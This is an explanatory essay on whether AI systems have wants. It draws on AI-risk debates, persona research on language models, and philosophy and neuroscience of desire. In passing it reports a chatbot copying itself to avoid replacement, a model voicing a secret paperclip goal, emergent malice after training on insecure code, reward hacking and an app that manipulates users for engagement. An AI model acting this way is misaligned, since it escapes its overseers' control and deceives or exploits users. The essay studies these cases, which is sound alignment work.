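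Arguments about AI risk depend on more than a pattern in behaviour, because they assume that people can't control or test what the AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive because it switched between two meanings of "want". One premise is that if someone uses an AI to complete a long task, the whole system wanted to complete it, which is true by definition if wanting only means steering around obstacles. The other is that an AI that wants something will undermine its owners' tests and safety measures, which is plausible if wanting means having a goal of its own that outlasts the prompt. The conclusion that an AI capable of long tasks will undermine its owners follows only if both premises use "want" in the same sense.

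Christiano also thought that Soares should treat the behaviour of language models as evidence. If people had expected ability and dangerous wanting to grow together, but only ability was growing, they ought to revise their view somewhat. He asked what task an AI would have to complete, without wanting anything, before Soares would revise his. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason from Soares. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that has consistently accompanied reward. On this account, the length of the task has no special importance.

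Another participant described how a system might finish a long task without a long-range want. In a six-month project, a person could review each hour of the AI's work and rate how well it seems to serve the final aim. Training on those ratings might produce an AI that wants the reviewer to approve of the next hour's work but doesn't care how the project ends. Companies often finish long projects this way. Somebody objected that there is plenty of wanting in companies, since employees want to please their bosses. The participant who gave the example agreed, but doubted that anyone's wants had to extend as far ahead as the project did, and thought shorter-range wants would be much less dangerous.

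### Replies to Christiano

One reader, trying to argue Soares's side, said that whether a system wants something depends on which parts the observer counts as the system. A language model alone may have no preference between roses and swimming pools. But suppose a program repeatedly asks the model for the next step towards healthy roses, carries out the step, and reports what happened. The program and the model together steer towards roses. Developers also have a reason to give such combined systems more responsibility as tasks get harder, because waiting for a person to clear each obstacle is slow. A dangerous optimiser might therefore emerge even if no one ever trained a model with goals of its own.

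Another participant answered that wanting is a matter of degree. He thought that language models with suitable prompts and supporting software do want things, though less than humans do, and that future systems will want things more. He accepted that a want which people can see and change would be very safe, but he didn't think "uncontrollable" should be part of the definition of wanting. He thought it better to settle first whether ability at long tasks brings wanting, and then ask separately whether people will be able to see and control what a system wants.

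Separating the questions removes the ambiguity but weakens the argument. If wanting includes wants that an owner can change at will, then showing that capable AI will want things is not enough to show that it will be dangerous. The case for danger now depends on Soares's claim that the target may differ from the intended one, which is the claim he argued for least.

The participant who had raised the six-month project pressed this point. He said that the goal-seeking in the agents of 2023 came from prompts and software that people had written and understood reasonably well. Nobody understood the language model, but there was no sign that it carried goals into new situations by itself. He added that this would change if developers used a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's ability came from it. Developers have since moved a long way in this direction, so his argument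 now applies to fewer systems. Being able to set a goal by prompt also protects only the person who writes the prompt, and in the Hugging Face attack that Levine describes, another AI agent supplied the goal.

Participants struggled to turn the dispute into a bet. One gave a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI would write novels able to win half of their blind comparisons with novels from a typical American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, such AI could remain roughly as tool-like as GPT-4. Raters' votes could settle the forecast about novels, but another participant replied that the real disagreement was about "tool-like", which nobody had said how to measure.

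### The chess program and the overturned board

Soares mentions chess as a case where an AI already shows some wanting. However its opponent moves, a strong program reliably steers the board into positions where the opponent is in checkmate. A critic replied that if he turned the board over, swapped some pieces in the middle of the game or refused to play the machine's moves for it, the program would do nothing to stop him. He argued that either the program wants to win, and knowing that an AI wants something is very little help in predicting how it will behave in the world, or it doesn't, and an AI can plan far ahead without wanting.

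Both men describe the program correctly. It overcomes the obstacles posed by legal chess moves extremely well, but fails at the first obstacle outside chess. Soares's definition requires an outcome to come about "despite a wide variety of obstacles". Chess has an enormous variety of obstacles if we count possible games, since there are vastly more than anyone could play, but by another standard those obstacles are all of a single kind.

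A useful definition therefore has to name the obstacles as well as the outcome. "The program wants checkmate" is too vague to be true or false. The program steers towards checkmate against any legal play, but not against people who tamper with the board. People rarely need to be this precise about one another. Anyone who hears that a woman wants to win a chess match can guess that she will object if her opponent pockets her queen, but nobody knows enough about a new machine to make the same guess.

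The range also depends on how people have connected a system to the world. One commenter considered an AI that only answers questions. If asked to design a fusion power station, it might anticipate difficulties and revise its plans as thoroughly as any agent, without ever removing an obstacle itself. Its behaviour would show little wanting, though its reasoning might be much the same as an agent's.

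The obstacle that matters most to Soares is a person trying to switch the system off. Success at long tasks gives less evidence than it may seem about how a system would respond. A system that completes a task 95 per cent of the time must be able to deal with common obstacles, but not necessarily with rare ones. If the owner tries to shut down the gardening system in one season out of a thousand, always letting her do so lowers its success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

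Soares expects the skill to be general, so he thinks a machine that has learned to get round frost and slugs will also get round its owner. He may be right, but this is a claim about how learning carries over to new situations, and neither the definition of wanting nor the survival of the roses establishes it.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody has seen

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the same gap in arguments that rely on Dennett. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the forum writer jbkjr (2021) urged AI researchers to ask how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour, instead of debating whether the system really is an agent. Shah mostly agreed and accepted the stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency, but he denied that it could be a foundation for arguments about AI risk.

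In those arguments, Shah said, an AI will do something new once people release it into the world, and this will lead to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the AI has the wrong goal and will pursue it. But if having a goal just means behaving in ways the intentional stance predicts, this explanation amounts to the claim that the AI will do something new and terrible because the stance has predicted its behaviour well so far. None of the behaviour observed so far involved human extinction, and Shah asked why anyone should expect the stance to keep predicting correctly when its predictions include extinction.

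For three summers, "it wants healthy roses" and "it wants high readings from the moisture sensors" might predict everything the gardening system does equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions once the system discovers that it can put the sensors in a bucket of water. An observer who has only the record of those summers can't tell which prediction to trust, much as Brown and Jones could both point to years of success with Ella.

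Shah listed other things that might support such a prediction, including how the system works inside, trends in the behaviour of successive systems, and knowledge of which solutions training tends to find. jbkjr replied that people could also require an account of a system's goals to hold in new circumstances, and that building one would mean making assumptions about the machinery that produces the behaviour. In jbkjr's view, the intentional stance would still explain what people mean by "agent", and the assumptions would explain why the predictions should hold in those circumstances. Shah agreed with all of this.

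Dennett had left room for such an addition. He distinguished the pattern in people's behaviour, which he considered beyond doubt, from a matching pattern in their brains, which he thought likely but unproven. Someone can doubt the matching pattern and still use the intentional stance to predict what a neighbour will do. But to predict what a machine will do in new circumstances, an observer needs some reason to think that whatever produced its familiar behaviour will keep working the same way. Soares gives a reason to expect a machine that is good at long tasks to be persistent, since such tasks require recovering from surprises, but he offers much less help in working out what it will persist in.

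## The views that language models inherit human wants and that they want nothing

Soares's argument applies to any system that does well at long tasks, however its developers built it. Language models are unusual, though, because they learn from text by people who wanted things. Some researchers think this training text is the best clue to what a model will persist in doing. Others think a machine could reproduce everything people have written about wanting without wanting anything.

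### A character learned from text

Marks and colleagues, who published their account with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explain how models would inherit human wants. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In one story involving a Claude model at this stage, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to track what each character believes and wants.

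In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the replies they prefer more likely. On this view, they are mostly teaching the model which character the Assistant is, and the wants belong to that character rather than to the network that generates its lines. Readers similarly attribute ambition to David, not to the paper he is printed on.

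We can therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply. Researchers trained models to put security holes in code when users had asked for ordinary programs. The models began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. The explanation is that a programmer who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious. When the prompts openly asked for insecure code, training on nearly identical code did not make the model malicious in general. This contrast is the best evidence for the view, because if training only strengthened habits, it would be hard to explain why the effects differed so much.

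Suppose developers reward the gardening system for telling its owner that her sick plants are healthy. It might learn only to misreport plants. But if it learns that the Assistant is a liar, it may also start lying about other things, such as the water bill.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and pushing the activity in that direction makes the model show more of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors found early in pre-training still steer the finished model, so post-training seems to adjust traits that are already there. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect the emotional content of a passage from a model's internal activity equally well before and after post-training. This supports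 the claim that these representations come from pre-training, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has emotions, because a model needs to recognise emotions to predict human writing.

Language models do not inherit human wants automatically, either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether developers could instil a desired character from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, against 49.3 per cent for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, which suggests that values learned from text may need further training before they affect behaviour.

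If language models inherit human wants, more of what people infer about the gardener will hold for the machine. Benson-Tilsen doubted that a machine with some of the traits of human wanting would have the rest. On the inheritance view it might, even if "wanting" groups traits as loosely as "weed" groups plants. The people a model learned from who had good sense about gardens usually also had some sense of when to stop, so a model that copies them may copy both.

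A language model may also copy a worse character. Researchers wrote the start of a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. They think the model treated the Assistant as an AI and gave it a goal that fictional AIs often have. They want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text, and cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour made assistants behave better and more descriptions of bad behaviour made them behave worse.

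### Training that moves away from human text

A model that talks like a person may still choose its goals differently. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models that could choose which goals to practise. The models chose differently from people, and telling them to act as human participants changed little. In a second experiment, most models also differed from people on measures such as how long they stuck with a goal.

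Defenders of the inheritance view can reply that nobody designed the Assistant to resemble an average participant in an experiment, and that the network is simulating a human-like character badly. Marks and colleagues give the second explanation for strange mistakes such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. This is reasonable for arithmetic, because an author who can't do a sum can't write a character who does it reliably. The explanation is riskier for goals, because if it covers every inhuman choice, no choice can count against the theory.

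Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the view that language models inherit human wants. Programs that started from random settings and studied no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so whatever they pursue cannot come from human characters. Marks and colleagues accept that far heavier post-training could give language models goals of this kind too. Their impression, which they do not claim to have measured, is that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making their account a noticeably worse guide.

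The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* notes that with enough reinforcement learning, the reasoning that models write out before they answer can become harder for people to read and a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The post argues that if the training only selected among human-like characters, this reasoning should stay broadly human-like.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes models respond less to instructions to adopt a persona, and can make them worse at role-play. This could mean that such a model holds firmly to one character, or that characters have less influence on what it does. Mixing varied personas into the training improved the models' role-play, so the loss is at least partly avoidable.

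A system can also pursue something that none of its characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch between characters according to which one holds the user's attention. For example, a gardening app could use one character to flatter its owner one day and another to alarm her about greenfly the next. Neither character need care whether she keeps reading, but the app as a whole keeps drawing her back. In the behaviourist sense the app wants her attention, and someone who studied only its characters would miss this. Marks and colleagues expect such switching to be crude and its aim to be easy to guess from the training.

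In another experiment, the researchers wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the model's task, either a probability puzzle or a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It gave the puzzle's side a probability of 88 per cent and the other side 1 per cent. Before post-training, the same model typically gave both sides about 50 per cent across many versions of the test. The preference had spread to text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The Assistant character's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

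The AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-seeking in models works through characters, according to a summary of an interview with him by Zershaaneh Qureshi. He allows that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, may be an exception. This is because a drive to score well may never have become fully part of the Assistant's character.

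### How much has to be human

Even a faithful copy of a decent character might not be enough to make a superintelligence safe. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a model playing a human-like character would not grow into a superintelligence as a human would, so it would end up with different values. The essay considers this fatal because it holds that a slightly wrong version of human values, pursued without limit, would lead to a future with almost nothing people care about.

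The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of this worry but thinks safe AI may need less human-like motives than the worry implies. By "human-like" he means built from concepts that people would recognise, whether or not any person has such goals. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would qualify if it understood paperclips as people do. He suspects that current systems have stranger motives than that. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from the claim that a system will behave strangely in some situations to the claim that it will seize power in the situations that matter.

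Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. An agent that wants as little lying in the world as possible might tell one lie to prevent five, but an agent that refuses to lie will not tell that one, even if it foresees that its honesty now will lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AI systems to refuse to seize power or resist shutdown in the way the second agent refuses to lie. They could still work towards distant outcomes when someone instructed them to, but only because following the instruction required it.

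Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that has matched honesty in every case so far. The difference might matter enormously if each had to create the most honest world possible. But if they only have to reject dishonest actions, the second AI can be safe as long as the two concepts agree on the cases it encounters. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which a program can do reliably without sharing the human concept of a cat, though the image it would rate as the most catlike possible might be bizarre.

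A machine therefore doesn't need to share the gardener's idea of a good garden in every detail, as long as it won't poison the sycamore or stop her from switching it off. The most important inference about her is now the one about what she would refuse to do.

The weak point is the search for plans. A filter that wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand may be good enough for a system that considers a dozen. A strong optimiser that considered a million harmful plans would find about a thousand that got through, and could choose whichever served its goal best. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. He thinks it is worst when a system has very many ways to take over, so he also wants to restrict what systems can do. He has most hope for systems of intermediate ability. Relying on smarter-than-human machines with alien motives still seems extremely dangerous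 to him. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself.

### Machines that only follow instructions

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks concern with a machine's motives starts from a mistake. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions as it reads its input and memory and produces output. Such a device can behave in very complicated ways, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like. But being unable to understand a machine is not evidence that it has desires. Fortnow attributes any behaviour that looks goal-directed to the machine's training, and worries more about how people will use AI.

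Fortnow is right that mystery is not evidence of desire. But his readers asked whether a human brain does anything other than compute. If it doesn't, something can follow simple instructions at the lowest level and still have desires. If it does, Fortnow needs to say what else it does. One commenter thought Rice's theorem helped the other side, because it gives people a practical reason to try Dennett's intentional stance. The point about training is also weaker than it looks, since the gardener's love of roses is still hers even if it came from her upbringing.

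### Having something at stake

A stronger argument that language models want nothing is based on what they lack. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* begins by checking famous anecdotes. One came from the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who told an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want them to shut it down. Transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research show that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The essay concludes that AI systems have shown no evidence of developing goals of their own.

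Hinton told the essay's author that he had relied on a different document, from Anthropic, and defended the general claim. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't work like this. She said that someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them.

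Mitchell is right about people, but her example doesn't settle whether the same is true of machines. A person fetching coffee also cares about other things and knows how much trouble a cup of coffee is worth. A machine may lack both traits unless it inherited them from humans.

The essay's main argument comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who belongs to the enactive school, which explains thinking by starting from how living things keep themselves alive. A cell must let nutrients in through its membrane or starve, but it must also keep itself separate from its surroundings or fall apart. Conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, and it must keep adjusting to them. Di Paolo thinks an AI could care about surviving only if it had a body organised in this precarious way. A chatbot's words do nothing to maintain the chatbot, so it has nothing at stake in getting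 them right.

He can imagine a machine that would care, a robot whose skills faded unless it used them but which overheated if it used them too much. Survival would be its basic concern, whereas Hinton treats survival as a means to finishing somebody else's task. Asked to do a job, the robot might suggest waiting until tomorrow, which would make it a much less convenient worker than today's language models.

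This is a serious account of what caring might be, but the gardening system could keep itself running to water the roses even if nothing was ever good or bad for it. Mitchell herself warns that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were "just role-playing". According to the essay, there is no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to. The attack on Hugging Face three months later shows that harmful instructions need not come from a person, though it doesn't show a will to live.

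The computer scientist David Bau (2026), in *The Art of Wanting*, also appeals to what is at stake, but he does so to argue about who should decide. He accepts that a plant "wants" to face the sun, but says that nobody consults a houseplant about urban planning, because its wants have no authority. He thinks the same is true of AI, however good it becomes at identifying goals. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, objected that he was himself a plant growing towards the sun, without the rich inner process that Bau seemed to have in mind. Bau answered that he wasn't talking about inner experience, and that people's choices count because people can be harmed and must live with the results. Someone who thinks that models inherit human wants could accept all of this.

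### Wanting as lacking

Needs alone don't separate living things from machines. In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, the philosopher David Hunter defines wanting as lacking something one needs. What a thing needs depends on what makes a good example of its kind. A good gear turns smoothly, so a dry gear needs oil, lacks it and therefore wants it. A sharp knife needs sharpness but doesn't want it, because it is already sharp. A pebble has no such wants as a pebble, since no pebble is a better pebble than another. (As a paperweight it might be too light.)

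Hunter does not base wanting on feelings or on a tendency to act. He observes that dictionaries still record the older sense of the word, in phrases such as "the wheel wants greasing". Unlike wheels, people can know what they want and choose what to do about it, but knowing that they want something need not make them pursue it. In one of his examples, a football coach knows that she wants more training, but she gives up coaching because the courses would fill her weekends.

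Hunter doesn't discuss AI, but his theory has odd consequences for it. The gardening system would want many things. With a broken moisture sensor, it would want a new one, just as a gear wants oil, even if it did nothing to get one. But suppose it started covering the lawn with artificial turf to improve its score. A good gardening system doesn't need artificial turf, so on Hunter's theory the system would want repair and not turf, however cleverly it obtained the turf.

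The owner wants to predict what the system will do next, but Hunter's theory identifies what would make it a better gardening system. The theory also challenges the argument from life by showing that a thing can have needs without being alive. Di Paolo can answer that a gear's needs come from the people who use it, whereas a cell's needs are its own. His account then requires self-maintenance in addition to needs.

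### What evidence could change

If the gardening system copied itself to another computer after learning that its owner would switch it off, Soares would say it wants to keep pursuing its target. Marks and colleagues would ask what sort of character runs away from its owner. Fortnow would say it carried out its instructions, and Di Paolo that nothing was at stake for it. Hunter would ask whether a good gardening system needs to outlast its owner's decision. They could all agree on what happened and still disagree about whether wanting requires needs or feeling, or only organised pursuit. To that extent, the dispute is about the word. Hunter is tempted by the idea that "want" has several senses and that he describes only one.

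Other parts of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could repeat the shutdown test without telling the system that its goal matters more than anything else. If the system never copies itself under ordinary instructions, the Quanta essay's explanation of Hinton's anecdote is correct. If it does, Hinton has evidence that survival can become a subgoal, though Di Paolo could still deny that the system cares about surviving.

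Researchers could build on the insecure-code experiment to test the view that models inherit human wants. They could train copies of a model on the same behaviour, with and without an innocent explanation, and repeat the comparison after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If the explanation stopped making a difference, the Assistant's character would no longer be a good guide to what the model learned. A goal that persisted across all the characters the model played, and made no sense for any of them, would be stronger evidence against the view.

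Models' statements about themselves are poor evidence for either view. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The inheritance view explains this well, since the model had learned how human shopkeepers talk. But a model could say it wants to go on living for the same reason, whether or not it actually does.

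Whether the system has feelings is a separate question. If switching it off would hurt it, its owner has a reason to hesitate, whatever she calls its states. Marks and colleagues think it plausible but highly uncertain that AIs have experiences. They also see a reason to treat AIs considerately even if AIs have no experiences, because a model may portray the Assistant as someone who believes that people have mistreated it, and a character like that may take revenge.

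## Do people's choices, words and feelings agree on what they want?

In discussing machines, we have assumed that the gardener wants her garden. She buys seed, says she loves the place and brightens when the roses open. Her choices, words and feelings agree, so we don't have to decide which of them counts as wanting. But a smoker who has sworn to quit may buy a packet, say he doesn't want to smoke, and hardly enjoy the cigarette. If wanting is a single thing, some of these signs must be misleading. But it may be several things that usually occur together in people, in which case asking whether a machine wants something is asking several questions at once.

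### Theories that pick one sign

In most philosophical theories of desire, one sign is essential and the others are side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five such theories and the problems with each.

A narrower version of the action theory says that people desire something if they tend to do what they believe will bring it about. This version still has counterexamples. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagines a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief itself makes him likely to serve that way, so the theory implies that he desires to double fault. The theory also has trouble with people who wish they had never been born, since no action could bring that about. Its defenders can reply that such wishes aren't real desires, and that producing action is the function of a desire, whereas the tennis player's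 belief produces it by accident.

On the pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. But a football fan enjoys a win because she wanted it. If the desire causes the pleasure, the two can't be the same thing.

According to another theory, to desire something is to believe that it is good, or for it to seem good to you. Rats want to get away from cats, but they don't seem to have any notion of goodness. If rats can desire things without one, it is unclear why people would need one.

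According to T. M. Scanlon's attention theory, a person wants something when her thoughts keep returning to it in a favourable light, so that she notices reasons for having it. The encyclopedia's example is Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. Her desire draws her attention to reasons for a win, but also to the score and to strangers discussing the game. The theory doesn't explain why only the first kind of attention should count.

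Schroeder's reward-learning theory allows a creature to desire sunny days without enjoying them, disliking clouds or doing anything to get more sun. Most people would say such a creature doesn't desire sunny days. Schroeder can answer that scientists sometimes discover what a familiar thing is by finding the cause of its usual signs, even if that cause could exist without those signs.

Holistic theories say that a creature desires something if it shows enough of the usual signs, without treating any one sign as decisive. One version requires an internal state that produces the signs, while another, close to Dennett's view, requires only that the creature's behaviour as a whole fits the pattern. Both versions work well for the gardener. For the smoker, a holistic theorist has to say how many signs are enough, and few have tried to.

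### Two senses of "want"

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "want". In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Chris Heathwood (2019) borrows a story from Justin Gosling, who has been working indoors all morning and longs for a country walk. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed friend, and Gosling goes to visit him instead, with a sinking heart. Gosling says he didn't want to visit his friend at all. A critic could answer that he was free to go for the walk and chose the visit, so he must have wanted the visit more.

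Heathwood thinks both are right, because they use "want" in different senses. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, and they want one thing more than another if they would choose it over the other. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them, and they want it more the more it appeals to them. Gosling wanted the visit in the first sense and the walk in the second.

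The two measures of strength can differ greatly. Heathwood adapts an example from Fred Feldman in which a woman called Lois takes some children to a museum, overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would give up almost anything else she wanted that day to avoid being eaten by one, so in the behavioural sense this is one of her strongest desires. The desire is fully satisfied, but that doesn't benefit her, since she never thought she was in danger.

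Heathwood argues that only satisfying desires of the attraction kind makes a person's life go better. His best evidence is a case in which two friends crave the last slice of pizza and one of them pretends to be full. She did what she chose and would choose it again, but she still made a small sacrifice. If choices alone showed what was good for her, it would be hard to say what she sacrificed. Economists often prefer the behavioural sense because they can measure it. Heathwood replies that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of well-being true.

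The behavioural sense of wanting is better for predicting where Gosling will be at three o'clock, but the other sense is better for planning a treat for him. An assistant that learned only from his choices might fill his diary with visits to unhappy friends, and each visit he made would give it more evidence that it was right.

### "Wanting" and "liking" in the brain

Philosophers use imagined cases to separate desire from pleasure, while the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have tried to do so in the laboratory. According to their review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), most researchers in the 1980s, including themselves, believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards.

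To test this, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure in animals that can't describe it. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. He and his colleagues therefore filmed rats' faces while sweet liquid ran into their mouths. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should have stopped showing signs of enjoyment. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions still showed them as usual, although they never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more, but their faces showed no more enjoyment.

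Berridge and Robinson write "liking" in quotation marks for the reaction to a reward, and "wanting" for the pull that the reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal. They call this pull incentive salience. They distinguish it from wanting without quotation marks, which is what people mean when they state a goal. A smoker who wants to give up but still reaches for a cigarette "wants" the cigarette.

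In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Berridge and a different Robinson, Mike, trained twelve rats with three metal levers. When one lever appeared, a pump squirted sugar water into the rat's mouth. When another appeared, the rat received salt water three times as salty as the sea. The third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

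After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a state they had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed it, nibbled it, and pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers hardly changed. Salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them, so they couldn't have learned from experience that they would now enjoy it.

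A simple model shows how this could happen. Leaving out later rewards, a cue's pull is its learned value plus the logarithm of κ, a number that represents the current state of the body and brain. In a rat with enough salt, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned value of, say, −2 has a pull of −2. If salt shortage raises the logarithm to, say, 5, the pull becomes 3, although the rat has learned nothing new. Multiplying the learned value by a positive number couldn't have this effect, because the result would stay negative.

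This experiment separates "wanting" from remembered "liking" but not from present "liking". Near the end of each appearance of the salt lever, more than 80 per cent of the rats licked their lips as if tasting something good. When the salt water came back later that day, they showed forty times as many signs of enjoyment as before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which describes earlier experiments of this kind, notes that both reactions to salt increase when animals lack it. The case for a real split therefore rests more on the dopamine experiments.

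Even within "wanting", different tests gave different answers about whether salt-hungry rats wanted salt. The lever attracted them at once, but Mike Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-hungry rats did not work harder at actions that had once earned them salt until they had tasted it again while hungry for it. Their choice of action apparently still depended on how salt had tasted before.

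### Does the split occur in people?

Several studies suggest that dopamine affects how much people want rewards but not how much they enjoy them. According to Terry Robinson and Berridge, drugs that suppress dopamine make people report less desire for rewards, including addictive drugs, but no less enjoyment of them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Berridge adds in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that a medicine that raises dopamine doesn't increase healthy people's ratings of pleasure. Some newer Parkinson's drugs act directly on dopamine receptors, and 15 per cent or more of the patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively. The urges usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

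People may also pursue something without knowing it. The researcher Marian Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons, one for a very weak dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them about equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In another experiment, thirsty people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than those who saw neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind of face changed how people rated their mood.

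These two experiments show that people's reports can miss something that affects their behavior. They don't show that the participants felt nothing, because a faint feeling might influence a choice without showing up on a mood scale.

People with depression may show the opposite split, wanting things less than their liking would suggest. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* reports a taste test in which participants rated how much they liked and wanted various foods, first from pictures, then with the food in front of them, and then while tasting it. When rating the pictures, people with depression reported wanting the foods less than other participants did, but not liking them any less. Someone who saw only that they didn't reach for food might wrongly conclude that they wouldn't enjoy it.

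The theory has critics, including Edmund Rolls. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he proposes that genes or learning specify a goal, and that this single specification explains both why an animal works for the goal and how it feels on reaching it. Evolution would then need only one set of instructions for both, which explains why the two normally go together. Rolls treats the "wanting" that Berridge studies as learned approach to cues, which may be only part of motivation. But the simplicity of this design doesn't show whether damage or drugs can separate motivation from feeling, and the dopamine experiments suggest that they can.

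It is also easy to mistake what an animal "wants". In *Wanting what hurts*, rats received stimulation of a region deep in the brain whenever they touched a rod that gave them electric shocks. They began climbing over a barrier to reach the rod. The study suggests that the rod itself may have become attractive while the shocks stayed unpleasant, so the rats may not have wanted the shocks.

*Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* points out that researchers often measure people's "wanting" by how hard they will work for a thing. This helps distinguish "wanting" from "liking", but wanting measured this way can't explain why people work hard, because saying that they want the thing would only mean that they work hard for it. Asking people to rate their wanting avoids this problem, but relies on them knowing how much they want the thing.

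### Forecasts, prices and reasons

Even without drugs or electrodes, people's answers about what they want depend on how and when somebody asks. Berridge and Aldridge follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in distinguishing between how good people expect something to be, how strongly they choose it, how good it is when it comes, and how good they later remember it being. A person who judged perfectly would give all four the same value.

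People often mispredict how happy something will make them. In *Location, Location, Location*, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to dormitories at random. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable dormitory than in an undesirable one, but after living there, the two groups were about equally happy. When making their predictions, the students had focused on the buildings, which differed, and neglected their friends and daily lives, which would be much the same anywhere.

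The psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers had exaggerated errors of this kind. Many studies asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, then later asked how they felt in general. When both questions concerned the event, people's forecasts were more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error still appeared in studies that avoided this problem. They disagree mostly about how large the error is, which matters to anyone who uses predictions like "I'd be miserable without it" to measure wanting.

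Choices and prices can also contradict each other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet is worth $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this every time they chose the safe bet. A common explanation is that people think mostly about the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price.

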